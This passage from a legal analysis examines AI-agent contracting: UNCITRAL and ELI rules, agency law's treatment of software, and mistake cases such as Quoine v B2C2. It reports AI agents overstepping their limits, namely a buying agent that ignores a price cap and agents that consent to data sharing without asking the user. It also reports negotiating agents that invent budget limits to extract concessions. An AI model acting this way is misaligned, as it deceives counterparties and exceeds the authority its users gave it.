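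The working group found it harder to decide which of the people connected with a system should be party to the contract. Its first draft principles closely resembled the European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022), which attribute an automated decision to the system's "operator". UNCITRAL's draft defined the operator as the person who controls the system and benefits from its operation. Delegates asked whether both elements were necessary. If control were enough, a hacker who seized the system could become a party to the contract. Online marketplaces were also difficult, because the marketplace controls the software but the contract is between a buyer and a seller.

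The final text drops the operator and looks for the user. One proposal was to name the person with the "strongest link" to the action, but others were wary of putting a new legal concept into the article. The phrase went into the guide instead, with a list of factors:

- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings and the action
- who benefited
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade usage and the parties' past practice

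The user need not have known about the particular action.

Delegates also disagreed about the words "for that purpose". If the purpose was to make a contract, the user's private intentions might become relevant again, but if it was to carry out the action, the rule was circular. The guide treats the purpose as carrying out the action, so the outcome of a difficult case will depend on the factors.

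During the drafting, the working group heard that an early version of the rule could attribute one message to several people. The final article refers to "the person", and the guide refers to the strongest link, which suggests that a court should normally attribute a message to only one person. UNCITRAL also records a question about what should happen if that person lacks the capacity to contract, and a suggestion that the rule might cover organisations without that capacity. The Model Law has no provision on either point.

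The Commission rejected a proposal to refer to the person "on whose behalf the system is used", partly because the phrase could cause uncertainty about the law of agency. Article 7 leaves that law in place. For example, if an employee uses a purchasing system for her employer, article 7 can identify her as the user, and agency law can then make the employer the party to the contract, without requiring the software to be anyone's agent.

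Attribution is also separate from liability. Article 7(4) leaves the legal consequences of an attributed act to other law. The Model Law does not cover the user's relationship with the system's supplier, so the paper firm could still pursue the developer under their contract.

### Intention and unexpected acts

Under article 7(3), nobody can deny attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. Delegates had considered an exception for users who took all reasonable measures to prevent an error. Critics objected that the exception would apply only to automated contracts, and that a clear rule would give users more reason to prevent errors. They also thought errors should be left to the law of mistake, since an order can be attributed to a firm even if the firm did not want it.

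A separate draft article offered courts guidance on judging a party's intention, knowledge and awareness. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and put into operation, which is close to the UETA comment that intention flows from the programming and use of the machine. But delegates noted in 2024 that a party often knows little about a system that another company runs. They thought courts could identify the relevant factors for themselves, and the Commission deleted the article. A court can therefore use the Model Law to decide whose act an order was, but it must look elsewhere for rules on what that person intended or knew.

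Article 8 deals with part of this gap. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user "could not reasonably have expected the action" and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. A dissenting opinion in *B2C2 v Quoine*, a Singapore case about trading programs, inspired the provision.

The Commission was divided over the article. Opponents considered it unworkable and a threat to basic principles of contract law, and they noted that businesses usually provide for such errors in their agreements. Supporters thought it would give people more confidence in automated contracting. As a compromise, the text that UNCITRAL (2024) annexed to its annual report puts the whole article in square brackets, and a footnote offers it to states that want a specific rule.

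UNCITRAL acknowledges in the guide that article 8 departs from its usual policy of applying the same contract law whatever the medium. A firm whose software places an order gets a defence that it would not have, at least in this form, if an employee had placed the same order by telephone. The article also borrows concepts from article 13(5) of the 1996 Model Law, a paragraph that legislatures have not widely enacted.

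### The paper order under articles 7 and 8

Suppose the law governing the paper order includes the 2024 Model Law without article 8. Article 5 defeats the argument that the order is invalid because nobody reviewed it. The companies have no agreed procedure for attribution, so article 7(2) applies. The firm deployed the AI agent, set the $10 limit and stood to receive the paper, so it is the user. The order is the firm's act even though the agent ignored its instructions. To avoid paying $60,000, the firm has to rely on national law, such as the law of mistake.

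Article 8 gives the firm another defence if it can show that it could not reasonably have expected the order. The supplier will reply that the firm chose unpredictable software and removed the confirmation step. But if that were enough to defeat the defence, article 8 would rarely help anyone who uses AI, even though UNCITRAL wrote it mainly for non-deterministic systems. It makes more sense to ask whether the firm could have expected an order of this kind. Earlier breaches of the price limit would count heavily against the firm. A clear warning from the developer might too, although the guide recognises that users may not understand technical information.

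The supplier's position depends on what it should have known. As under the law of mistake, the best evidence is the contrast between this order and the firm's earlier ones. If this was the firm's first order, 5,000 boxes might look like a normal order from a large customer. Since nobody at the supplier saw the order either, a court would have to decide whether the supplier should have known information held by the pricing program.

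If both conditions are met, the supplier cannot rely on the order. The guide confirms that article 8 can defeat a claim that a contract exists at all, but the article does not allow the order to be reduced to 500 boxes at $10.

The article also restricts only the supplier and, unlike article 14 of the Convention, sets no deadline for objecting. Read literally, it would let the firm wait to see whether the price of paper rose before deciding whether to object. A court might prevent this by relying on article 3, which requires it to have regard to good faith when interpreting the Model Law.

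### European model rules and contract terms

The *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* provide more detailed rules for consumers. The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts proposals for European law, adopted them in 2025. They attribute a digital assistant's actions to its user by default, with an exception in article 22. They also cover the design of digital assistants, the contracts under which companies supply them, and the suppliers' liability to third parties. A shopper whose assistant bought the wrong shoes might have one dispute with the shop and another with the assistant's supplier. The Institute's rules also cover the shopper's relationship with the supplier, which UNCITRAL leaves to other law.

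The Institute is also working with UNCITRAL on terms that businesses could put into their contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), the current version, is a working draft from May 2026 that the Institute's governing bodies have not approved.

Under the draft validity term, neither company may challenge a contract solely because software acted without human supervision. The parties cannot make a contract legally valid just by agreeing that it is, but they can promise not to raise this objection. The draft attribution term makes each party bear the legal effects of its system's actions. It then offers four options for unexpected outcomes, which would affect the paper order differently:

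| Rule | Does the order bind the firm? | Does it matter what the supplier should have known? | Must the firm object promptly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7 alone | Yes, unless other law releases it | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| Articles 7 and 8 | Not if both conditions of article 8 are met | Yes | No stated deadline |
| Draft term, option A | Not if the outcome was "unexpected" as the contract defines it | Not as a separate condition | No |
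| Draft term, option B | Yes, unless the supplier agrees to release it | Not as a separate condition | Yes |
| Draft term, option C | As under option A, but the firm may choose to keep the order | Not as a separate condition | Yes |
| Draft term, option D | As under option A | Not as a separate condition | Yes, or the order binds it |

Options A, C and D can protect the firm more than article 8 does, because the firm need not show that the supplier had reason to notice the problem. Option B protects it much less, because a supplier expecting $60,000 has little reason to release the firm.

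The contract's definition of an unexpected outcome also matters a great deal. One definition refers to limits in the contract, such as a maximum of 1,000 boxes per order, which the supplier can program its own system to check. Another refers to limits the user set in its software, which the supplier may be unable to see. A companion term reduces the risk from these hidden limits by requiring each party to make its settings match the contract.

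### Where the texts are in force

Most enactments are of the oldest text, the 1996 Model Law. According to the guide, over 90 states had enacted it by the time UNCITRAL adopted the 2024 Model Law. UNCITRAL's online list, which includes laws that the text only influenced, gives 88 states and 171 jurisdictions, because it counts places such as New South Wales and Queensland separately. A status overview of 1 September 2026 (UNCITRAL, 2026) includes China, India and France among the enacting states, but not Germany or Japan. A listed country has not necessarily adopted every article.

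The Convention has spread less widely. It was in force in 18 states in 2024, and more than 30 had enacted its substantive provisions. Singapore and Russia have joined it, while China and South Korea have signed but not ratified it. The September 2026 overview has no column for the 2024 Model Law, so it does not show whether any state has enacted that text.

Some countries may adopt the 2024 rules as part of a larger package. *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article on the Canadian legal site Slaw, describes a new model statute meant to help Commonwealth states adopt UNCITRAL's more recent model laws. UNCITRAL's secretariat is also preparing to merge six of its own texts into one. In the May 2026 note, UNCITRAL raises the possibility of applying article 7 beyond contracts to all automated messages in commerce and trade. The rule might then determine, for example, who is responsible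 for a customs declaration filed by an AI agent.

The European Commission was an observer on the European Law Institute's consumer project. In slides from November, Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) lists a pilot project on "Novel forms of contracting" alongside the EU's revised directive on defective products. The events page for the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Algorithmic Contracts* listed a High Level Forum on Automated Contracting for 5 December 2025. Six months after the slides, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner still expected legislation based on the Model Law or the consumer rules to take time, because national and regional lawmakers probably had more urgent priorities.

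## Can a program be an agent in the law of agency?

Neither UETA nor the UNCITRAL texts prevent the paper-buying firm from arguing that its AI agent had no authority to order 5,000 boxes at $12. That argument comes from the law of agency, and it works only if software can have authority. According to the most influential American text on agency law, software cannot have it.

### How agency works

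The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, published the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* in 2006. A restatement summarises judge-made law, and courts often follow it although they don't have to.

Agency begins with mutual assent. The principal agrees that someone else will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. They don't need to sign anything. The principal can give new instructions as the work goes on and can dismiss the agent.

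The agent also owes fiduciary duties, which are the duties of someone trusted to look after another person's interests. They include putting the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own, taking reasonable care, passing on relevant information and keeping the principal's property separate (Desai and Riedl, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2026). A human buyer who took a secret commission from a paper supplier would be disloyal even if the paper was good and cheap. Because of the duty of loyalty, the principal doesn't have to list everything the agent mustn't do.

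Actual authority depends on what the principal has told the agent, but instructions always leave gaps. In Desai and Riedl's example, an employer tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. She probably has authority to do so, because she can reasonably believe her employer would accept the cost. If he had told her to spend no more than $100, that belief would be unreasonable.

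Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led an outsider to believe. A firm that makes someone its purchasing manager gives suppliers reason to think she can place ordinary orders, and the firm is bound by those orders even if they exceed a spending limit the suppliers don't know about. Her own claim to have authority isn't enough, because the suppliers' belief has to come from something the firm said or did.

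A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal, which means adopting it after the event. To do so, she must know the important facts and accept the whole deal. A principal who learns what the agent has bought and then uses it has usually ratified the purchase.

Finally, agents can be liable themselves. An agent who names her principal and stays within her authority is not normally a party to the contract. If she conceals that she is acting for someone else, the outsider can enforce the contract against her. If she claims authority she lacks, she normally has to compensate the outsider, because the law treats her as having guaranteed that authority.

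### The case against treating software as an agent

Under a comment in the *Restatement*, software can be neither a principal nor an agent: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." An instrumentality is a tool through which a person acts, so there is no second party whose authority a court could examine.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) calls this the apparent consensus but points out two weaknesses. The words "at present" suggest that better technology could change the rule. The comment also relies on a single article from 2000 and ignores earlier scholars who disagreed.

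Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the *Restatement*'s sole Reporter, or chief drafter, defended its position in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). According to Mik's review of the article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), DeMott regards an AI agent as a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys, and as the legal agent of neither, however independently it works. Agency is a consensual relationship between two persons, in which the agent takes on fiduciary duties and can be liable for losses, so an agent needs assets of its own. DeMott also warns that borrowing parts of agency law for AI risks separating the law's terms from the rules that give them meaning.

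Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland reaches the same conclusion, drawing on British and Australian law as well as American. He considers "AI agent" a technological label, according to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026). An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot assent to anything, take on fiduciary duties, hold property or answer for its own wrongs.

The point about assets proves little by itself, since an employee with no savings can still commit her employer to a contract. A court's power to order her to pay and to pursue her future earnings matters more.

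Loyalty is a more serious obstacle. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that the user may never see the settings that make a shopping agent favour its developer's commercial partners. A human buyer who took an undisclosed commission for favouring certain sellers would be in breach of duty, and her principal could claim the commission from her. The software has received no commission and undertaken no duty, so the user needs a claim against the developer, and calling the software an agent doesn't provide one.

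### The case for treating software as an agent

Chopra and White argue for a change by comparing programs with human employees. If the law treats software as a tool, the user is responsible for everything it does, including acts that would not bind the user if a human employee had done them. Chopra and White find this acceptable for simple programs, but expect that as programs gain more discretion, holding users liable for erratic behaviour will sometimes be unjust and economically inefficient.

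Chopra and White would instead give the program authority without making it a person. Its authority would cover the contracts it had both permission and the means to make. The paper agent had the means to buy 5,000 boxes, because it could place orders in the firm's name, but it lacked permission. The Roman slave shows that the power to bind someone else doesn't require legal personality, but they also have to answer objections about consent and mental capacity.

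On consent, they reply that Anglo-American law doesn't require a contract between principal and agent, and that the principal need only be willing to let the agent bind her. This answers only half the objection, since the *Restatement* also requires the agent to consent. A court would have to drop that requirement for software or pretend that the software had met it.

Chopra and White suggest judging a program's mental capacity by what it does. A shopping site that sends the buyer the right details and updates the seller's records does the same work as a telephone clerk, but more reliably. Courts could treat the program as if it had intentions, because that is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. But Chopra and White concede that the law requires an agent to be of sound mind and to understand the nature of the act, and that this rule would have to be adapted for programs without human-like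 intelligence.

Today's AI agents make some of these replies more persuasive. In 2006, DeMott compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Kolt considers such descriptions out of date because AI systems can now withhold information and deceive people. He also quotes Matthew Scherer, a legal scholar who observes that agents under agency law are expected to use discretion and sometimes to disobey. The *Restatement* itself says that no agent is "an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands", which is also a fairly good description of an AI agent.

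But DeMott's argument applies however capable the software is. Software that perfectly imitated a purchasing manager would still lack the legal position that makes a manager's consent, loyalty and liability possible. More capable software does strengthen the argument that users need protection from unpredictable software, but a court can provide some of that protection without agency law.

Chopra and White describe an approach based on the reasonable-person test of assent. A court could hold a firm to whatever a reasonable supplier would think the firm had agreed to by running the software. This would cover deals the firm didn't know about, but it might not cover an absurd one. Chopra and White distinguish between autonomous and erratic behaviour. A good employee, for example, makes decisions without asking but stays within predictable limits.

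### The paper order under both approaches

If the AI agent is a tool, the order is the firm's act, as it is under section 9 of UETA, and the firm owes $60,000 if the supplier delivers.

The firm doesn't bear every outcome, however, because it keeps its defences based on mistake and hacking. It may also recover some of its loss from the developer, but it shouldn't count on this, because Desai and Riedl expect the terms of service for AI agents to disclaim perfect operation, as those of ordinary software do. The firm would at least have the paper it bought, which it could use or resell.

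If the AI agent is a legal agent, the first issue is actual authority. No reasonable buyer would think that the firm's instructions covered this order. The firm's case would be weaker if it had asked only for "enough paper at a good price", because a court might then have found that the order fell within the agent's discretion. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel 2026) notes that the more freedom a user gives an AI agent, the harder it is to say which deals the user has accepted.

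The supplier would then argue apparent authority, which requires showing that the firm led it to believe the AI agent could place such an order. The firm might have registered the software as its buyer on the supplier's ordering system, or paid for earlier large orders without complaint. In that case the $10 limit wouldn't protect the firm, because the supplier didn't know about it. The firm could still have a stronger case if the order was far larger than usual.

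DeMott also thinks apparent authority could be a basis for liability when someone presents a tool to outsiders as if it had authority. Mik doubts that the doctrine fits, because it assumes that the outsider sees two parties, an agent and a principal, and a customer dealing with a shopping bot may see only the shop. She adds that the problem is worse when two AI agents deal with each other, as they did in the paper order. Nobody at the supplier had any belief about the AI agent's authority when the supplier's pricing program made the sale. A court would have to use what people at the supplier believed when they opened the account, or ask what a reasonable supplier would have believed.

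If there was no apparent authority either, the firm can refuse the order, provided it does nothing to ratify it. If it learns of the purchase and puts the paper in its storeroom for use, it will probably owe the full price. It cannot keep 500 boxes and return the rest, because ratification applies to the whole deal. The firm could speculate by ratifying if the price of paper rose and refusing if it fell, but the supplier can end this by withdrawing before the firm ratifies.

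If the buyer had been human, the paper supplier could sue her for claiming authority she didn't have, but it can't sue the AI agent. Chopra and White suggest a product liability claim against the developer. That claim would be difficult in the United States, because product liability usually covers injury and property damage and leaves purely financial losses to contract law. The supplier probably has no contract with the developer of its customer's software.

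| How the law treats the buyer | Does the firm owe $60,000? | Who else might pay? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent as a tool | Yes, unless contract law releases the firm, for example because of a mistake | The developer might reimburse the firm |
| AI agent as a legal agent with apparent authority | Yes, with the same contract defences | The developer might reimburse the firm |
| AI agent as a legal agent without any authority | Only if the firm ratifies the order | Possibly the developer, though the supplier's claim would be weak |
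| Human buyer without any authority | Only if the firm ratifies the order | The buyer, for claiming authority she lacked |

Chopra and White don't consider the missing claim against the agent a great loss, because outsiders seldom rely on it. But without it, this supplier would have nobody to sue. The firm chose the software, wrote the instructions and removed the confirmation step, so it was much better placed than the supplier to prevent the order. That is a good reason to prefer the tool approach here. Chopra and White expected that approach to last for some time "on grounds of convenience and justice".

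### Why the label can protect the user

On paper, calling software an agent rather than a tool makes its user less responsible, because an agent's authority limits the user's liability in a way that doesn't apply to tools. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, argues that agency law is therefore least useful when AI is most autonomous and opaque.

The same problem arises when software injures someone. A business is normally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. It usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's wrongs, because it doesn't control how the contractor works. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's warning that, if courts applied this reasoning to AI, operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

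Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that autonomy increases the user's exposure. A principal who tells an agent to "negotiate the best available terms" takes the risk of how the agent uses that freedom. In one of their experiments, two AI agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions, without templates or tactical instructions, and reached agreement every time. The AI agents introduced terms that nobody had given them and made up budget limits to win concessions. Gervais and Nay compare this to a human agent's misrepresentations, which generally bind the principal when made within the scope of her authority.

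The disagreement is partly about what "autonomy" means. Gervais and Nay mean discretion that the principal has granted, which widens the agent's authority. Oliver is concerned with a lack of supervision, which can reduce the principal's liability for wrongs. The paper firm gave its AI agent little discretion and no supervision, so the firm would benefit on both counts.

Gervais and Nay would probably answer that the firm had held the software out as its buyer and shouldn't be able to complain that "the AI went too far". That answer works only if the supplier can prove apparent authority. Gervais and Nay also read UETA and E-SIGN as requiring the software to act within its authorised scope, but section 14 of UETA contains no such condition. Adding that condition would weaken a rule that protects suppliers.

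Sometimes the user deserves the protection. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how AI agents respond to "dark patterns", interface designs that manipulate people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The study appeared in the proceedings of CHI 2026, a human-computer interaction conference. They built imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one of 16 dark patterns, and gave six agents an ordinary task on each site.

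One task was to subscribe to a content creator on a page with a confusingly worded checkbox about personalised advertising. An AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o assumed that subscribing required consent, and agreed to share the user's information for advertising without asking the user. Agents running on Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3 also failed, while one running on Gemini 2.0 passed. The other two, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent, stopped to ask the user. When a data-sharing box was already ticked, the first four agents all left it ticked, although two of them had noted it in their written reasoning.

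In the second part of the study, 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and supervised recordings of Operator doing the other eight. Of those who worked alone, 45.5% avoided the confusing checkbox, compared with 81.8% of those supervising. Supervision raised the avoidance rate for ten of the 16 patterns, left it unchanged for four and lowered it for two. Each rate comes from only a few people, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the legal problem than as a measure of how often it occurs.

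If the software is a tool, its click counts as the user's, and she has agreed to share her data unless consumer or privacy law protects her. If agency law applies, she can also argue that the software exceeded its authority. Her instruction to subscribe authorized whatever was necessary or incidental to subscribing, and consent to advertising was neither. The site would struggle to argue that it reasonably relied on the AI agent's apparent authority, because its own misleading design caused the click.

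A general rule that software has limited authority would help both the subscriber and the paper firm, although their opponents behaved very differently. The website's operator caused the mistake it wanted to benefit from, whereas the paper supplier only accepted an order. Rules against deceptive design and the law of mistake could help the subscriber without also releasing the firm from its order.

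### Borrowing parts of agency law

Kolt avoids the question of status by using agency law to analyse problems without asking whether it directly applies to AI. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, but doesn't specify which platform to use, what to sell or which sales methods are acceptable. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt thinks AI agents will need similar rules of interpretation, perhaps backed by a duty of loyalty.

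To assign liability, Kolt would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He also draws on a rule in the *Restatement* that makes principals liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents would reduce the incentive to leave software unsupervised. It would still favour an injured person less than strict responsibility for a tool, because that person would have to prove carelessness. Kolt also questions whether liability should be limited to foreseeable harm when AI agents are so hard to predict.

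Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. Human agents obey partly because they fear dismissal and lawsuits, which don't deter software. But engineers can build software to stay within limits that a person could ignore.

Desai and Riedl's main example is the application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program may send requests to another. A shop's API might reject any order that lacks a product number, a delivery address, payment details and proof of the customer's identity. It could also require an AI agent to state whom it is acting for and how much it may spend. If the supplier's system had required a spending limit, the paper order would not have gone through. Desai and Riedl think such systems could enforce duties of disclosure more reliably than the law does with people. They also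 find that computer science has no equivalent of the duty of loyalty, and want developers to include it when training AI systems.

This approach depends on AI agents using the API. The agents in Tang and colleagues' study instead operated web pages designed for people, which don't require a statement of authority. Shops can try to keep such software out, as Amazon has done in its dispute with Perplexity. If they don't, a court will still have to decide who is responsible for what the software clicks.

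Gervais and Nay borrow the most from agency law. They call AI systems "non-personal agents" and attribute the systems' conduct to human or corporate principals. In their view, this achieves every practical aim of proposals for AI personhood while keeping people responsible. But agency law also releases principals from responsibility for acts outside the agent's authority, and makes the agent liable instead. Anyone who applies the rules on attribution and release to software has to find a substitute for the agent's liability.

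### Two cases that did not make software an agent

People often cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as a case about an AI agent that bound its principal. In 2022 a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards, and the airline refused him the discount. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives".

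The tribunal took the airline's argument as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and rejected it in February 2024. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay damages for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's information accurate. The tribunal didn't need to decide what the chatbot had authority to promise. The airline's argument would have been weak even if the passenger had spoken to an employee, since businesses are generally responsible for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

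The alleged agent in *Mobley v. Workday* is a company, Workday, rather than the software it sells to employers for screening job applications. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software. US discrimination statutes apply to an employer's agents as well as to the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday the task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she gave preliminary permission for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

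The judge reasoned that Workday could be an agent because its product allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, which a spreadsheet or an email program doesn't do. The more of the employer's decision-making the software took over, the stronger the case for treating its vendor as the employer's agent.

The same reasoning might help the shopper whose AI agent secretly favours certain retailers. If the company that runs the service has agreed to buy on her behalf and under her control, it might be her agent and owe her a duty of loyalty. Its terms of service would probably deny this, but courts look at the actual relationship as well as the label. A court could also give "agent" a narrower meaning in a shopping dispute than in a discrimination statute. But the company, unlike the software, can consent, owe duties and pay damages, so DeMott's and McCullagh's main objections don't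 apply to it.

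## Whose knowledge and intention count when programs contract with each other?

Whether a court treats the AI agent as a tool or as a legal agent, the firm that ordered 5,000 boxes of paper can still argue that the order was a mistake. To succeed, it usually has to show that the supplier knew or should have known about the mistake. But the supplier's pricing program made the sale with nobody watching, so it isn't clear whose knowledge a court should examine. Judges in Singapore disagreed about this in a case where two trading programs had agreed on a price about 250 times the market rate.

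### Why contract law needs a mind

Software can pass the objective test of agreement, which depends on how a reasonable person would understand each side's conduct. In his newsletter, profhoffman, the law professor David Hoffman discusses an example in which one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts. A reasonable observer would think they had made a deal.

Hoffman points out that there is also a subjective requirement. The person who wants to enforce a contract must have believed there was one, so nobody can enforce an offer they knew was a joke. In the widget example, no human believed anything about the deal when the models made it.

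The law of unilateral mistake applies the same idea to the terms of a contract. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), the sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The earlier negotiations and the custom of the trade made the error obvious, so the buyer couldn't hold the sellers to the quoted price.

The mistake normally has to concern a term of the contract, not just the reasons for making it. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer who wanted old oats bought new ones from a farmer after seeing a sample. The contract stood if the farmer knew only that the trainer thought the oats were old, but not if he knew that the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats.

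Singapore has two versions of the doctrine. At common law, the contract is void, as if it had never existed, if the other party actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. The second version comes from equity, a more flexible body of rules that English courts developed alongside the common law. It applies even if the other party only ought to have known of the mistake, provided that party also behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, so it stands until the mistaken party cancels it.

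These rules work well enough when only the mistaken party uses software. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describe how an American got a General Motors dealer's chatbot to sell him a new car for $1. He must have known that no dealer would agree to that price, so he would have had trouble enforcing the deal however the chatbot worked. If he had used a program to bargain for him, there might have been nobody who knew of the dealer's mistake when the deal was made.

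### Thirteen trades in the middle of the night

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, both sides used programs. Quoine ran an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others have someone to deal with. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges and made about 98% of the market-making trades.

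On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program that placed orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The program could no longer get outside prices and stopped placing new orders. Quoine received no warning because the program's alerts were off. Over the next six days the list of open orders shrank.

Two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The platform regularly used the open orders to calculate whether their assets covered the loans. On the night of 19 April, with hardly any normal orders left, it calculated that their assets were too low. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best available price so that they could repay.

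The best available price came from B2C2, a trading company whose director, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost all of its software. The software usually calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the platform. In case there were too few orders, Boonen had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for nearly 3,093 bitcoin. Pulsar, which was supposed to pay most of this, had about 13.5 bitcoin.

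At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because the user agreement described filled orders as "irreversible", and for breach of trust.

Quoine pointed to a notice on its website saying it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The courts held that the notice wasn't part of the user agreement, because Quoine hadn't properly drawn users' attention to it. That left mistake as Quoine's main defence. It argued that Pulsar and Tomita had believed they were buying at close to the market price, and that Boonen had designed his software to profit from such errors.

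In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Judge Simon Thorley of the Singapore International Commercial Court found for B2C2 on its claims for breach of contract and breach of trust. But he declined to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, which had become much more valuable since the trades, and left the amount of damages for a later hearing. On appeal, all five judges rejected the trust claim because Quoine had treated customers' coins more like bank deposits than like trust property, but four of them upheld the contract claim.

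### The programmer's state of mind

The majority stressed that both programs were deterministic. Neither party knew that a contract would be made or on what terms, so there was no point in asking what they were thinking at midnight. The judges instead traced the price back to the person who had chosen it.

Under their test, Quoine had to show that Boonen set the fallback price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and that he meant to take advantage of such a mistake. "Constructive" knowledge is what a reasonable person in his position would have known. The court would also consider anything the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the contract was made. If Boonen had heard about the fault on 15 April and left his software running to profit from it, B2C2 could well have lost.

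The evidence favoured Boonen. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. He had wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in strange market conditions. He didn't know about Quoine's fault until after the trades. Thorley had called the programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. Boonen's email came too late to prove what he knew beforehand, and the majority thought a man who had planned to exploit such a fault wouldn't have reacted as he did.

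The majority found another flaw in Quoine's defence. Both programs had worked as designed, so Pulsar and Tomita were mistaken about the platform's reliability, not about a term of the contract. The judges compared them to a company in a 2008 English shipping case that had settled a claim after getting a date wrong. The settlement was binding even though the other side had noticed the error and kept quiet. On this reasoning, people who trade through deterministic software will rarely be mistaken about a term unless the program itself contains an error, such as a misplaced decimal point.

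Both points rested on the majority's view of risk. The traders had chosen to deal through programs and hadn't negotiated a right to review the results, so the majority saw no reason to give them one afterwards.

Under this rule, a programmer can benefit from not thinking ahead. Boonen knew that an error might lead to a trade at 10 bitcoin, but Thorley found that he "did not turn his mind in any detail" to the circumstances. A more careful programmer who had listed the likely causes, and realised that nearly all of them were errors, would have been in a weaker position. The equitable version of the doctrine reduces this problem a little because it covers what the programmer should have realised, but it also requires unconscionable conduct.

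### Lord Mance's reasonable trader

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown, or believe that every trade ever made at his fallback price would be an error. In an ordinary case of mistake, a court considers the state of the market when the parties made the contract, but the majority looked only at what Boonen knew in advance and so left out the most revealing evidence.

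Lord Mance asked instead whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened could have thought it was anything but a serious error. Boonen's own email showed that the answer was no. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Lord Mance wrote, and people who use them don't accept the results of an obvious malfunction.

He agreed that this wasn't a mistake about a term and relied on equity, which would make the trades voidable rather than void. A court could then refuse to cancel them if that would hurt an innocent third party. Third parties could have been affected here, because B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, though nobody argued that the resales prevented cancellation. He also thought that Quoine's carelessness shouldn't decide the case, since the same problem could arise without carelessness, for example if a mouse ate through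 a cable.

| Question | Trial judge | Appeal majority | Lord Mance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were Pulsar and Tomita mistaken about a term? | Yes, the price | No, only about how the platform would work | No, but the mistake was just as fundamental |
| Whose state of mind matters? | The programmer's when he wrote the program | The programmer's or operator's, up to the time of the contract | That of a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances |
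| Could Quoine cancel the trades? | No | No | Yes |
| Did Quoine hold the bitcoin on trust? | Yes | No | No |

Lord Mance's approach gives the more natural result at 250 times the market rate, where even the trader who profited could see at once that something had gone wrong. It would be harder to apply at three times the market rate. A court would have to decide with hindsight how abnormal a price must be to undo a trade, and traders who had lost money would have a reason to sue. The majority's rule is more predictable and encourages platforms to write proper cancellation clauses. Lord Mance replied that people could also write clauses about misrepresentation and duress, yet the law protects them if they don't. UNCITRAL's optional article 8 on unexpected actions is closer to his view.

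### When nobody chose the price

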